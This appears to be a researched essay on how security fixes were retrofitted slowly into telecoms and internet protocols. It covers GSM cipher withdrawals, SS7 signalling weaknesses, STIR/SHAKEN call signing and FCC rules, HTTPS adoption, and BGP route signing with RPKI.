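When a GSM phone connects, it lists the ciphers it supports and the network picks one. A modern phone on a well-run network normally gets a strong cipher, which protects the call against someone who only listens. But the phone can't verify that the network is genuine, so it will also accept an impostor's instruction to use a weak cipher or none.

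GSM also uses the same session key whichever cipher the network picks, so an attacker who recovers the key by breaking a weak cipher can decrypt anything encrypted with that key under a strong one. Barkan, Biham and Keller showed in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* that even networks using only A5/1 or the later, better A5/3 were exposed as long as their customers' phones still accepted A5/2.

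An automatic coupler protected the brakeman whenever it met another automatic coupler. But adding a better cipher to both the phone and the network doesn't protect the phone from someone impersonating the network until the phone also stops accepting weak ciphers. This second step is harder to sell, because a phone that refuses weak ciphers may get no service on an old network, and its owner will probably blame the phone.

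### The withdrawal of A5/2

In 1999 Marc Briceno reverse-engineered both GSM ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2, from a phone. Other cryptographers broke A5/2 almost immediately, but their method required knowing part of the unencrypted data. Barkan and colleagues removed that requirement in August 2003. Their attack let a personal computer find the key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation.

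Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a timeline by an open-source telecoms project, traces the industry's response through minutes of its security meetings. By November 2004 the GSMA's board was willing to phase A5/2 out. Nobody at the standards meeting knew how this would affect operators that had only A5/2, because those operators did not attend. In July 2006 some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove the cipher while operators were using it, and the operators who needed persuading were mainly in North America. The blogger laforge found this strange in *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM*, since American operators should have had access to A5/1 all along. The minutes do not name the operators or give their reasons.

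The GSMA's security group argued that removing A5/2 from phones would affect these operators very little. A phone without A5/2 could still connect to their networks unencrypted, and this would be no less safe, since A5/2 gave no real protection. The networks already had to allow such connections because the earliest GSM phones were not required to support A5/2. Some people worried that customers would see a warning that their call was unencrypted. The group replied that operators could turn the warning off. This answered the objection but left customers unaware that others could listen in.

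Manufacturers promised in July 2006 to withdraw A5/2 by the end of the year. An industry certification body developed tests to check that new phones no longer included it, and the standards committee changed the specification. The GSMA closed the project in July 2007, four years after the practical break and eight years after the first published break.

### The slow arrival of A5/3

ETSI and its partners published A5/3 in May 2002, before anyone had a practical attack on A5/1. They wanted phones and networks to support it by October 2004, and made it mandatory for new phones that year. In May 2007 the GSMA's security group found "virtually no support" for it and warned that the industry had no backup if A5/1 failed. A5/3 was not tested on a live network until November 2009, in Switzerland, with ten handsets from seven manufacturers.

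Hardware was part of the problem. The A5 ciphers had to run fast, so manufacturers built them into chips, and an operator might have to replace equipment to add a new one. The security group did not start work on requiring networks to accept new ciphers through software until 2009. Phone manufacturers and network operators also faced the difficulty that had held back couplers. Neither gained much by adopting A5/3 first, because both the phone and the base station had to support it.

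The need to coordinate does not explain every delay, because operators also seem to have put off repairs that they could have made alone. GSM let each operator choose its own method for checking a customer's SIM card and replace that method by issuing new cards. Many had copied an example called COMP128, which researchers broke in 1998. The GSMA was still working on its withdrawal in November 2009, and the GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidelines* (2026) still tell any remaining users to phase it out as soon as possible. Operators may have delayed because eavesdropping harmed their customers more than it harmed them.

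They also had reassuring advice from GSMA, which in a statement from about 2009 called the latest research on A5/1 "a long way from being a practical attack" and praised the cipher as effective and resilient. Around the same time, the German security researcher Karsten Nohl published a code book for breaking it. ITPro's *GSM encryption key revealed* reported that this affected 80% of the world's mobile phones. *A5/1 is in the Air* (Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues, 2025) credits Nohl's group with the first practical attack in nearly real time, around 2010.

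### GEA-1, a banned cipher that stayed in phones

GSM's data service, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection, had its own ciphers. ETSI's experts designed the first, GEA-1, in 1998, again on the condition that companies could export it. Its key has 64 bits, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that breaking the cipher takes about 2^40 trials, roughly 17 million times fewer than trying every 64-bit key.

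The researchers also tested a million random variants of the design, and none came close to the same weakness, so they concluded that the designers had put it there on purpose. The number 2^40 fits this explanation, because French rules of 1998 let people use and import a cipher without special permission if an exhaustive search took no more than 2^40 trials. ETSI never published the export limit its experts were working to, so the link to the French rule is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

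ETSI barred GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but in 2021 the team still found it in current Android and iOS phones, according to their research cluster, CASA (2021). One member, David Rupprecht, blamed manufacturers for not following the standard properly. The standard was also poorly enforced. According to *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, the industry added test cases for disabling GEA-1 only after the team had disclosed the problem. A phone works just as well with a forbidden cipher as without it, so a manufacturer that isn't tested may not notice the cipher. The industry's plan for withdrawing A5/2 had included such tests.

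The practical danger was small by then. Most data travelled over 4G, and apps and websites usually added encryption of their own.

### How much A5/1 remains

To measure which ciphers networks use today, Koch and colleagues built five receivers from inexpensive radio dongles and Raspberry Pi computers. The receivers recorded 565,115 cipher mode commands, the messages a base station sends to set a phone's cipher. The recordings were made at ten sites in and around Bonn over 88 days, from December 2024 to March 2025. The commands came from Germany's three largest operators, which the researchers did not name. A5/4, the newest cipher in the table, is a version of A5/3 with a 128-bit key.

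| Operator | A5/1 | A5/3 | A5/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 55.8% | 28.1% |
| B | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| C | about 3% | 55.1% | 41.8% |

These averages weight every site equally. Two sites supplied nearly three-quarters of the commands, so a simple total would mostly have reflected those two.

The figures cover only 2G connections, and a phone may receive a cipher command for a routine location update as well as for a call, so they do not give the share of calls or customers with weak protection. The receivers missed unencrypted connections, because a network sends no cipher command for those, and listened to only one of the two frequency bands that GSM uses in Germany. Most sites had one receiver that monitored the operators in turn, so the three sets of figures come from different days. Ten sites around one city can't represent a country, although the differences between operators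 were similar across sites.

The researchers also could not tell whether old phones or old base stations kept A5/1 in use. At operator C, its use stayed low and steady day and night, which suggests that machines such as sensors were using it. At operator B, its use rose and fell with people's daily routine. The researchers never saw B use A5/4, so B's equipment may not support it.

Koch and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Estonia's three operators, in which two used only A5/1 and none used A5/2. The German percentages also imply that A5/2 was not used there. The withdrawal of A5/2 seems to have worked, at least in these two countries, while A5/1 remains in use because nobody has ordered its removal.

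### What 3G, 4G and 5G repaired

ETSI's *3G Security; Security Principles and Objectives* (2000) listed the weaknesses of GSM that 3G would correct, including false base stations and the lack of a flexible way to improve security over time. A 3G phone checks that the message asking it to identify itself is new and comes from its own operator, which an impostor cannot easily fake. 3G also used longer keys, and its designers planned to publish the cipher.

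The repair was not complete. Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, in *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security*, explain that a 3G phone learns only that its operator has approved the network, without learning which network it is. 4G closed this gap by making the keys depend on the network's identity, and 5G added a way to encrypt the subscriber's permanent identity. (The signalling between operators had weaknesses of its own.)

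However, the engineers kept 3G compatible with GSM, because operators would run both networks side by side and hand calls from one to the other. Most later phones therefore also support 2G and fall back to it when they find nothing newer. On 2G, even a modern phone doesn't check that the network is genuine. An attacker can force a phone onto 2G by making newer networks seem unavailable, and Koch and colleagues still regard such downgrades as a significant threat.

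Jøsang and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 7 billion phones could use 2G. Manufacturers did not offer phones without 2G because their coverage would have been worse. Many governments also wanted to keep the power to have encryption switched off so that the police could listen in.

Operators have begun to close 2G networks, notably in the United States, where T-Mobile was dismantling its 2G network by early 2025. In many other countries, 2G still serves old phones, smart meters and vehicle trackers, and covers places that newer networks don't reach. Some payment terminals in France still used it in 2022, according to *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2022).

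Phone makers now let owners avoid 2G's weak encryption by blocking 2G connections. Google added a setting to turn off 2G with Android 12 in 2021, and Apple's Lockdown Mode, meant for people at high risk of attack, has blocked 2G since 2023. Both are optional, so they help only people who know about the problem and can manage without 2G coverage.

### Did the standards bodies fail?

laforge's verdict on the industry is harsh. In this view manufacturers and operators showed no interest in fixing serious holes, had no plan for replacing a cipher, and learned nothing from A5/2. The last charge has good evidence behind it. After 2003 everyone knew the danger of sharing one key among several ciphers, yet A5/3 went into use with the same arrangement, so A5/1 could now undermine A5/3 just as A5/2 had undermined A5/1.

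The standards bodies did somewhat better. They had A5/3 ready years before A5/1 was broken, set a date for it and complained when companies ignored the date. According to Osmocom's timeline, their security groups did what they could. But they had no penalty like the one in the Safety Appliance Act, and for GEA-1 they didn't even have a compliance test.

Arguably, mobile networks also get a regular chance to replace weak security, because a new generation arrives about every ten years. Operators bought 3G and 4G mainly for faster data, and better security came with them, so nobody had to persuade operators to pay for it separately. New phones and base stations could also support the same protections from the start. This worked far better than adding A5/3 to the old system.

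A new generation of mobile network protects only the connections that stay on it. Jøsang and colleagues contrast 2G with Wi-Fi, whose first security scheme appeared in 1999 and was declared obsolete by its standards body in 2004. The comparison slightly overstates Wi-Fi's success, because declaring a scheme obsolete does not remove it from people's homes. A household can also replace its router, whereas a phone has to work with networks its owner does not control. Still, no comparable decision has ended the use of the 2G cipher A5/1, although a working group of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, advised operators in 2017 to stop using it where practical.

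The GSMA's 2026 guidelines still recommend keeping A5/1 active in phones and networks to support old equipment, with A5/3 or A5/4 preferred wherever possible. They also warn that a compromised cipher can undermine stronger ones on the same device. According to the guidelines, most operators may never learn of these recommendations and probably use whatever settings their suppliers deliver. If so, equipment suppliers come closest to controlling which ciphers networks use, and changing their default settings would reach more networks than another recommendation to operators.

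## Telephone signalling and caller ID

GSM's ciphers protect a call only between the phone and the nearest base station. Beyond that point, carriers have to tell one another where each customer is and where to send calls and texts. Since the 1980s they have done this through Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which has no built-in way to check who sent an instruction. Carriers also had no way to check the number that appeared as caller ID. American regulators have mostly let carriers decide how to deal with SS7. For caller ID, Congress ordered a retrofit called STIR/SHAKEN, in which carriers digitally sign their calls, and set a deadline of June 2021. Five years later, a little over half of calls arrived signed, according to one vendor's data.

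### A network for companies that trusted one another

Engineers developed SS7 in the 1970s and standardised it around 1980. States then owned the telephone networks, tightly controlled access and assumed that other operators were trustworthy, according to GSMA's *SS7* (2025). The designers did not include encryption or authentication, which proves who sent a message. Modern methods for both were not yet in wide use, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. The omission was probably what Liebowitz and Margolis call a second-degree error, one that people later regret but could hardly have avoided.

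Standards bodies had less excuse in the 1990s and 2000s, when ETSI and others extended SS7 to handle roaming, text messages and mobile data and still gave little thought to security. The network now had to keep track of where every phone was. When a customer travels abroad, the foreign network sends the home network an SS7 message that the phone has arrived, and the home network then sends calls and texts there. Someone who can send convincing fakes of these messages may be able to locate a phone or receive its texts. Many banks and websites send login codes by text, so someone who intercepts a code can use it to get into an account.

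A company needs an address on the SS7 network, called a global title, to send such messages. Some operators lease their global titles to other firms, and EFF identifies this as the way hostile users get in. One operator can therefore give network access to a firm that operators elsewhere know nothing about.

By 2024 the main weaknesses in telephone signalling had been public for more than a decade, as EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, told the American telecoms regulator. Governments have exploited them on a large scale. EFF cites 2023 research by Gary Miller and Citizen Lab, who found that networks in Saudi Arabia had sent millions of requests to locate the phones of Saudi users travelling in the United States. The requests continued for months, several an hour for each person.

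### Firewalls, and a successor with similar flaws

If an operator insisted on authentication, it would have to reject nearly every SS7 message from abroad, and its customers could no longer roam. Operators have instead installed firewalls that filter out messages that look suspicious. An operator can do this alone and protect its own customers immediately, which was not true of automatic couplers. But a firewall can filter messages only by their content and route, and a hostile request may look just like a routine one. Customers can't detect an attack, so they can't easily choose the operator with the better firewall.

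The move to 4G improved encryption on the radio link but did much less for signalling. Operators adopted a newer signalling system called Diameter, which can encrypt the connection between two neighbouring machines. But roaming messages often pass through several companies, and the last one has no proof of where a message began. Diameter also had to support the same roaming functions as SS7 and work alongside it. EFF found that Diameter shares many of SS7's problems, including location tracking.

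Most operators stay connected to SS7 for international roaming, even after closing their own 2G and 3G networks. EPIC (2024) noted that a phone on an upgraded network may still switch to SS7 for calls and texts.

### What the FCC has required for signalling

In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, asked whether carriers' defences were working. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and their lobbying group replied that their firewalls worked well and that they did not need audits or a requirement to report success rates to the government. Kevin Briggs, a telecoms security specialist at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, disagreed. He had seen reports of one person in the United States tracked through the signalling network in March 2022, three more in April, and several thousand suspicious messages in May. Briggs did not publish the reports, so outsiders could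 check neither his evidence nor the carriers' assurances. Operators don't have to disclose how many hostile messages get through, and no public figure exists for the share of customers who remain exposed.

Experts working for CISA concluded in June 2022 that American networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". CISA kept their report from the public for four years. EPIC requested it in 2024, sued in 2025 and released a redacted copy on 19 November 2026.

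Senator Ron Wyden, whose staff had seen the report in 2023, said that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks, in which suspected Chinese hackers broke into at least nine American telecoms companies. But two former officials told Gallagher, who covered the report's release in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), that the hackers had not used SS7 to get into the networks, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. So better SS7 firewalls would not have kept them out, but the general security standards that Wyden wanted might have.

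In January 2025, in response to Salt Typhoon, the FCC did impose a general duty on carriers to secure their networks. It ruled that they already had this obligation under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law on police wiretaps. BGR's *AT&T, Verizon, And T-Mobile Customers Should Be Worried About The FCC's Ruling* explains that this would have let the FCC fine carriers that failed to comply. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC withdrew the ruling as unlawful and ineffective. Carr argued that the law covered wiretaps in limited parts of a network and said that carriers had agreed to install security patches faster, review who had access to their systems and disable unnecessary outbound connections. Commissioner Anna Gomez objected that the ruling had been one of the "only meaningful regulatory responses" to the attacks.

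Carr may be right about the statute, but the carriers' promises are voluntary, like the GSMA's advice on ciphers. The regulator may also be poorly placed to judge those promises. Peterson, in *Why the US still won't require SS7 fixes*, attributed the regulator's earlier inaction to weak leadership on cybersecurity and a shortage of technical staff, which often left it relying on advice from the companies it oversees.

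### How a carrier signs a call

The FCC has gone much further on caller ID. The company that starts a call supplies the caller's number, and the other carriers traditionally passed it on without checking it. A business may have good reason to show its main number instead of the one it is calling from, but a fraudster can also show a bank's number. This is known as spoofing, and automated dialling lets fraudsters do it to millions of people.

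STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for proving where a number came from. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards, wrote the underlying protocols (STIR). ATIS, a North American telecoms standards body, worked with an industry group, the SIP Forum, on the rules for using them (SHAKEN). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process, which has three main steps:

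1. The originating carrier puts the caller's number, its own name and a statement of what it knows about the caller into a small digital token. It signs the token with a private key that only it holds.
2. The token travels in the message that sets up the call, together with the address of the matching public key. Any carriers in between pass it along.
3. The receiving carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone has altered the number on the way, the check fails. The carrier can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

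The statement about the caller is called an attestation and has three levels, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine defines as follows:

| Level | Does the carrier know the customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No direct relationship with the caller | No |

A carrier needs a certificate proving its identity to sign calls. It can get one from any of 11 approved authorities after obtaining a token from the system's administrator. Certificates expire, and the industry's governing body can revoke a carrier's token, so this body is a potential control point.

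### Why signatures get lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls by internet protocol (IP). Many carriers still exchange calls over older digital links whose signalling cannot carry the token. The token is lost when a call crosses such a link, and converting the call back to IP does not restore it.

A call therefore loses its signature if any link on its route is old. If 80% of links used IP and a call crossed three of them at random, its signature would survive about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 90%, it would survive about 73% of the time. Real routes are not random, but the principle still holds. It is the same as for automatic couplers, except that a coupling involves only two cars and a call may pass through many companies.

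Figures from Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call-analysis services to carriers, fit this explanation. According to the GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), 85% of calls exchanged between the largest American carriers in 2025 were signed, and 93% of those had an A-level attestation. Only 17.5% of calls between small carriers were signed, which TNS attributes to their slower move to IP. TNS sells a service that helps small carriers move to IP, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation.

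Earlier data also suggest that the links between carriers matter at least as much as their willingness to sign calls. The largest carriers signed 80% of their calls in the first half of 2023, according to the GSMA's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023). But only 17% of the calls they sent to smaller carriers that year arrived with a signature, according to the GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024). For calls between the largest carriers, the share was already 85% in 2023, and it did not rise in the next two years.

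Small carriers have less money and fewer technical staff to replace old equipment. They also get only part of the benefit, because a signature mainly helps the person receiving the call, who may be another company's customer.

### The TRACED Act and its exemptions

Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. It told the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN in the IP parts of carriers' networks by 30 June 2021, and allowed more time in cases of undue hardship. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists the main transition rules:

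| Who received more time | Until |
|---|---|
| Small carriers with at most 100,000 lines | June 2023 |
| Small carriers without their own network facilities | June 2022, shortened from 2023 |
| Services already due to close | June 2022 |
| Carriers unable to obtain the token needed for a certificate | No fixed end |
| Small carriers originating calls by satellite | No fixed end |
| Non-IP parts of any network | No fixed end |

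The FCC shortened the second extension because it found that these companies were a likely source of illegal robocalls. It also closed some gaps. In 2022 it extended the duty to sign calls to gateway carriers, which bring in calls from abroad, and in 2023 to some of the carriers in the middle of a route.

The remaining hardship extensions matter little. Only 105 companies, about 1% of those in the FCC's database, had claimed they could not obtain a token when FCC staff checked. The exemption for non-IP networks, which Congress wrote into the Act, matters much more. It lasts until the FCC finds that a workable way to authenticate calls on those networks is available. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that, in the meantime, a carrier can meet its obligations either by upgrading to IP or by certifying that it is helping to develop a solution. The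 second option is much cheaper, and a carrier can keep using it as long as the work continues.

The FCC's strongest enforcement tool is its Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports that the database holds over 11,000 filings and that carriers may accept calls only from companies listed in it. Companies that break the rules can lose their connection to everyone else, as under the coupler law. But the coupler law required the safety device itself, whereas a telephone company can enter the database without having implemented STIR/SHAKEN if it claims an exemption and files a plan for limiting robocalls.

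### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, has published monthly figures since April 2021 from hundreds of carriers that use its products. The share of calls that arrived signed rose from 42.3% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) to 54.8%, the highest on record, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Only 33.8% of all calls arrived with an A attestation.

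TransNexus does not explain the jump of more than twelve percentage points in four months. The FCC proposed stricter rules in May, and some carriers may have acted early. A few large companies may have replaced old links, or the mix of TransNexus customers may have changed. The signed share must have fallen between late 2024 and this jump, even as more carriers gained permission to sign, because the 48.8% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026) was a level TransNexus had not seen for 20 months. TransNexus blamed routes over non-IP links. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), it suspected that some companies choose such routes deliberately to hide that a call came from them.

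### What signing did to robocalls

A signature shows which carrier vouched for a call and, at level A, that the caller had a right to the number. It does not show that the caller is honest, though the level is some guide to whether the call is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B calls and 7.8% of C calls.

However, A calls are so common that they account for many of the robocalls. Of every 1,000 calls that arrived that month, 338 had an A, 57 a B and 80 a C. At the rates above, about 5.4 of the A calls, 2.2 of the B calls and 6.2 of the C calls were robocalls. So about 39% of the robocalls with a known level had an A, the highest level. A carrier that blocked every C call would stop about six robocalls and 74 other calls per 1,000 calls received.

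In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), the ten signing carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave the top rating, an A, to 98.6% of the calls they signed. In August they gave it to 71%. Some of these ratings are probably false, since a carrier judges its own customers and earns money from their calls.

Others may be correct and still mislead, because a fraudulent caller can use a real number instead of spoofing one. In a fraud that TNS describes, criminals place calls through a SIM box, a device holding many mobile SIM cards. The carrier sees an ordinary customer calling from a number that belongs to the SIM card, and signs the call with an A. The FCC (2025) likewise complained that robocallers get around the protections through internet-phone companies that have access to genuine numbers.

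Signing seems to have made the largest networks less attractive to robocallers. By TNS's count, the seven largest carriers originated 8% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2022 and 2% a year later. TNS credits STIR/SHAKEN for the drop, but a smaller share does not show that the total number of robocalls fell, because the callers may have moved to smaller carriers.

The total number of robocalls has not clearly fallen. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated in *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) that October's volume was nearly 24% lower than a year earlier, but that the total for the first ten months of 2025, 44.5 billion, was almost 2% higher than in the same months of 2024. The total measures fraud only roughly, because some automated calls, such as appointment reminders, are lawful and welcome. Nobody can observe how many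 robocalls there would have been without signing, and the available figures offer no comparison like the one between American and British brakemen. Signatures also help investigators trace a call to the company that let it in, but this benefit may not show up in the total for years, if at all.

### Proposals to close the gaps

In 2025 the FCC proposed to end the exemption for non-IP networks. Carriers would have two years either to upgrade to IP or to adopt one of the methods ATIS has developed for getting signature information past old links. One method, which requires an agreement between each pair of carriers, puts the attestation into spare fields of the older signalling or sends calls with each attestation level over a separate group of lines. In another, a carrier uploads the token to an internet server before the call enters the old link, and the carrier at the far end retrieves it.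 Like the steam hoists that once put new wheels under railway cars, these methods let traffic through while leaving the old equipment in place. In December 2025 the FCC's staff still listed the exemption as in force.

In December 2025 the FCC also required internet-phone companies with direct access to American numbers to make new certifications about robocalls, public safety and national security. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, this applies to companies that already had access as well as new ones, so older companies did not keep the looser terms they had entered under. In November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers, as Phillips reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026).

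The FCC's proposals of May 2026 go further. Carriers would have to investigate and monitor any company that sends them calls, and cut it off if the evidence suggested that it was passing on illegal calls. The current rule requires only reasonable steps against high volumes of such calls. The FCC suggested base penalties of $2,500 per call for failures in these checks and $1,000 per call for a false attestation. Per-call penalties could make false attestations very expensive for a company that signs millions of calls, if the FCC can prove them and collect the money. In July the FCC also proposed tighter entry checks and audits for the database.

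Stricter checks also burden ordinary customers. A separate proposal from April 2026 would make carriers collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second telephone number from every new or renewing customer. Bode, a writer for the technology blog Techdirt, reported in August that 16 groups had objected on privacy grounds. Such a rule would make it hard to keep anonymous prepaid phones available, although some people have legitimate reasons to use them.

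The May proposals would also require carriers to block IP calls that arrive without a signature, except for emergency communications, and would ban them from deliberately using an old link when an IP route is available. Companies that have put off signing would have a strong reason to start, because otherwise their customers' calls would be blocked. Calls that begin on old networks could still get through, because the first carrier to move some of these calls onto IP would have to sign them. But that carrier usually doesn't know the caller, so it could honestly give only a C. The share of signed calls could therefore approach 100% even if many signatures revealed little about who was calling.

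## Encryption on the web and security in internet routing

Congress ordered American carriers to sign their calls, but website owners and internet providers have mostly decided for themselves whether to close similar gaps in two open protocols. HTTP, which carries web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another where to send traffic, had no way to check whether an announcement was true. By late 2025, at least about 97% of the public pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser loaded over an encrypted connection. In early 2026, about 60% of internet routes had a matching signed record, but far fewer networks checked those records.

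### How the web got encryption

Tim Berners-Lee announced the web in August 1991 as a way for scientists to share information. Anyone who controls part of the network between a website and its reader, such as a Wi-Fi operator, can read or change a page sent over HTTP. HTTPS encrypts the connection and requires the site to prove its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site.

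HTTPS existed long before most sites used it. Gelbmann (2019) recalled in *50% of the websites now redirect their traffic to https encrypted pages* that around 2009 it was still mainly for online shops and banks. Certificates were hard to install and cost up to hundreds of dollars a year, according to the Internet Health Report (2018), while much of the harm from eavesdropping fell on visitors. Let's Encrypt (2017) noted that HTTPS took 20 years to reach just under 40% of page loads.

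Large websites switched to HTTPS after widespread tampering and surveillance became public. In 2014 Google announced that its search engine would favour HTTPS sites, though only as "a very lightweight signal". In September 2015 Let's Encrypt, a new nonprofit certificate authority, issued its first certificate. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server can obtain and renew them automatically.

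Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai, EFF and IdenTrust paid to get Let's Encrypt started, according to ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs it. IdenTrust, already a certificate authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates so that existing browsers would accept them. Without this backward compatibility, the free certificates would have produced error messages and been useless. By September 2018 Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day, helped by website builders such as Squarespace and Shopify that had included it in their services.

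Browser makers meanwhile made HTTP less attractive. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning people against typing passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages, and Chrome later labelled every HTTP page "Not Secure". Browsers also limited some powerful features to HTTPS pages, so sites had to switch to use them. Governments played a small part. The White House required HTTPS for US federal websites, but nobody ordered private sites to adopt it.

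The table shows the share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS. The figures for 2014 and 2024 come from *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Mozilla staff. The others come from Let's Encrypt's announcements, including *Looking Forward to 2019* (Aas, 2018) and *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates* (Aas and Gran, 2020).

| Date | Page loads over HTTPS |
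|---|---|
| 2014 | under 30% |
| Late 2015 | under 40% |
| June 2017 | about 58% |
| Start of 2018 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |
| End of 2024 | over 80% |

Chrome's figures are higher. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Part of the difference arises because Mozilla's long-running measure understates HTTPS. Using newer measurements from over 140 million users in early 2025, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 92.1% of page loads used HTTPS, 5.5% went to local addresses such as a home router, and 2.4% used ordinary HTTP. Without the local addresses, the HTTPS share was about 97.5%, close to Chrome's figures for public sites in October 2025, which ranged from nearly 97% on Linux to over 99% on Android and Mac.

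Nobody has separated the effects of free certificates, search ranking and browser pressure. The share was already rising before Let's Encrypt opened, and Kerschbaumer and colleagues don't say which cause mattered most. The difference between large and small sites offers a hint. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that most desktop browsing already used HTTPS in February 2017, although half of the top sites still used HTTP by default and most small sites' servers did not support HTTPS. The early rise therefore owed much to a few very popular sites, which could easily have paid for certificates. Free and automatic certificates probably mattered more for the small sites that came later.

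### How hard browser makers could push

Browsers were a strong control point because a few companies could penalise millions of websites without contacting any of them. But users' tolerance limited how harsh the penalties could be. While much of the web still used HTTP, a label was the strongest warning that would not spoil browsing, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). A label also appears too late, after the browser has already made the insecure connection.

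Mozilla offered a stricter Firefox setting that asked permission before opening any HTTP page. Only about two million people turned it on, and a third of them turned it off. Like the phone settings that block 2G, this optional protection reached few of the people it could have helped. In 2025 Firefox began to try HTTPS first for everyone and fall back to HTTP if that failed. Mozilla (2025) estimates that this raised HTTPS requests by at least 1.5%. The fallback keeps old sites working, but an attacker can also trigger it by blocking the secure connection.

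A site can prevent this kind of downgrade by telling browsers never to use HTTP for it again. A browser receives this instruction only after it has connected to the site securely, so the first visit remains exposed. To protect that visit, browser makers ship a built-in list of sites that must always use HTTPS. The list had about 106,000 entries in early 2025, covering a tiny part of the web but many of its busiest sites.

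In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public HTTP site. It does not ask again about a site the user keeps visiting. Google had announced the change a year earlier and contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many of them could have switched to HTTPS without much difficulty but had not got round to it. In Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and less than 1% saw three or more (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). The same prompt in 2015 would have interrupted people constantly, and they would probably have ignored it or changed browsers, so Google could impose this stronger penalty only after most sites had switched.

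Much of the remaining HTTP traffic is local. Many home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can verify who owns it, and Chrome exempts such addresses from the prompt. Adoption also varies by country. In Mozilla's data, HTTPS carried 98% of page loads in Denmark but only 51% in Sudan and 55% in Myanmar. Other HTTP traffic goes to old sites that nobody maintains. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that browsers could keep opening these sites but refuse HTTP sites created after a fixed date. Browser makers, rather than a legislature, would then set the transition rule, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell a site's age.

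### Why BGP believes any announcement

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses BGP to announce the blocks of addresses it can reach. Its neighbours pass the announcement on and add themselves to the path, so distant networks learn where to send traffic. BGP dates from 1989 and has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true.

A network can claim addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose a bank's network announces a block of 1,024 addresses and an attacker announces 256 of them. Routers use the narrower block, so traffic for those 256 addresses goes to the attacker wherever the false announcement spreads. The attacker can discard the traffic or try to read it. HTTPS limits what an attacker can read or alter, but it can't return the traffic to the right network. Engineers have known of this weakness in routing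 for decades (Wolff, 2024, *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?*).

### Signing routes and checking them

The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised a remedy, Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in 2012. It has two steps:

1. **Signing.** The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that states which network may announce it. Most holders do this through one of the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses.
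2. **Checking.** Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement that matches a record is valid, and one that contradicts a record is invalid. If no record exists, the result is "not found". A network that enforces the check discards invalid announcements and accepts the rest.

Signing works only if other networks check the signatures. A distant network that doesn't check may still send the bank's traffic to the attacker, even if the bank has signed its addresses. Checking also can't protect a bank that hasn't signed.

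Hermoso (2026) reports in *Routing security in APAC* that 60.3% of routes using IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, were valid in February 2026, while 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid. The same paper reports that only 26.6% of measurement points were protected by checking. If signing and checking were spread at random, they would coincide in about 16% of cases (0.603 × 0.266).

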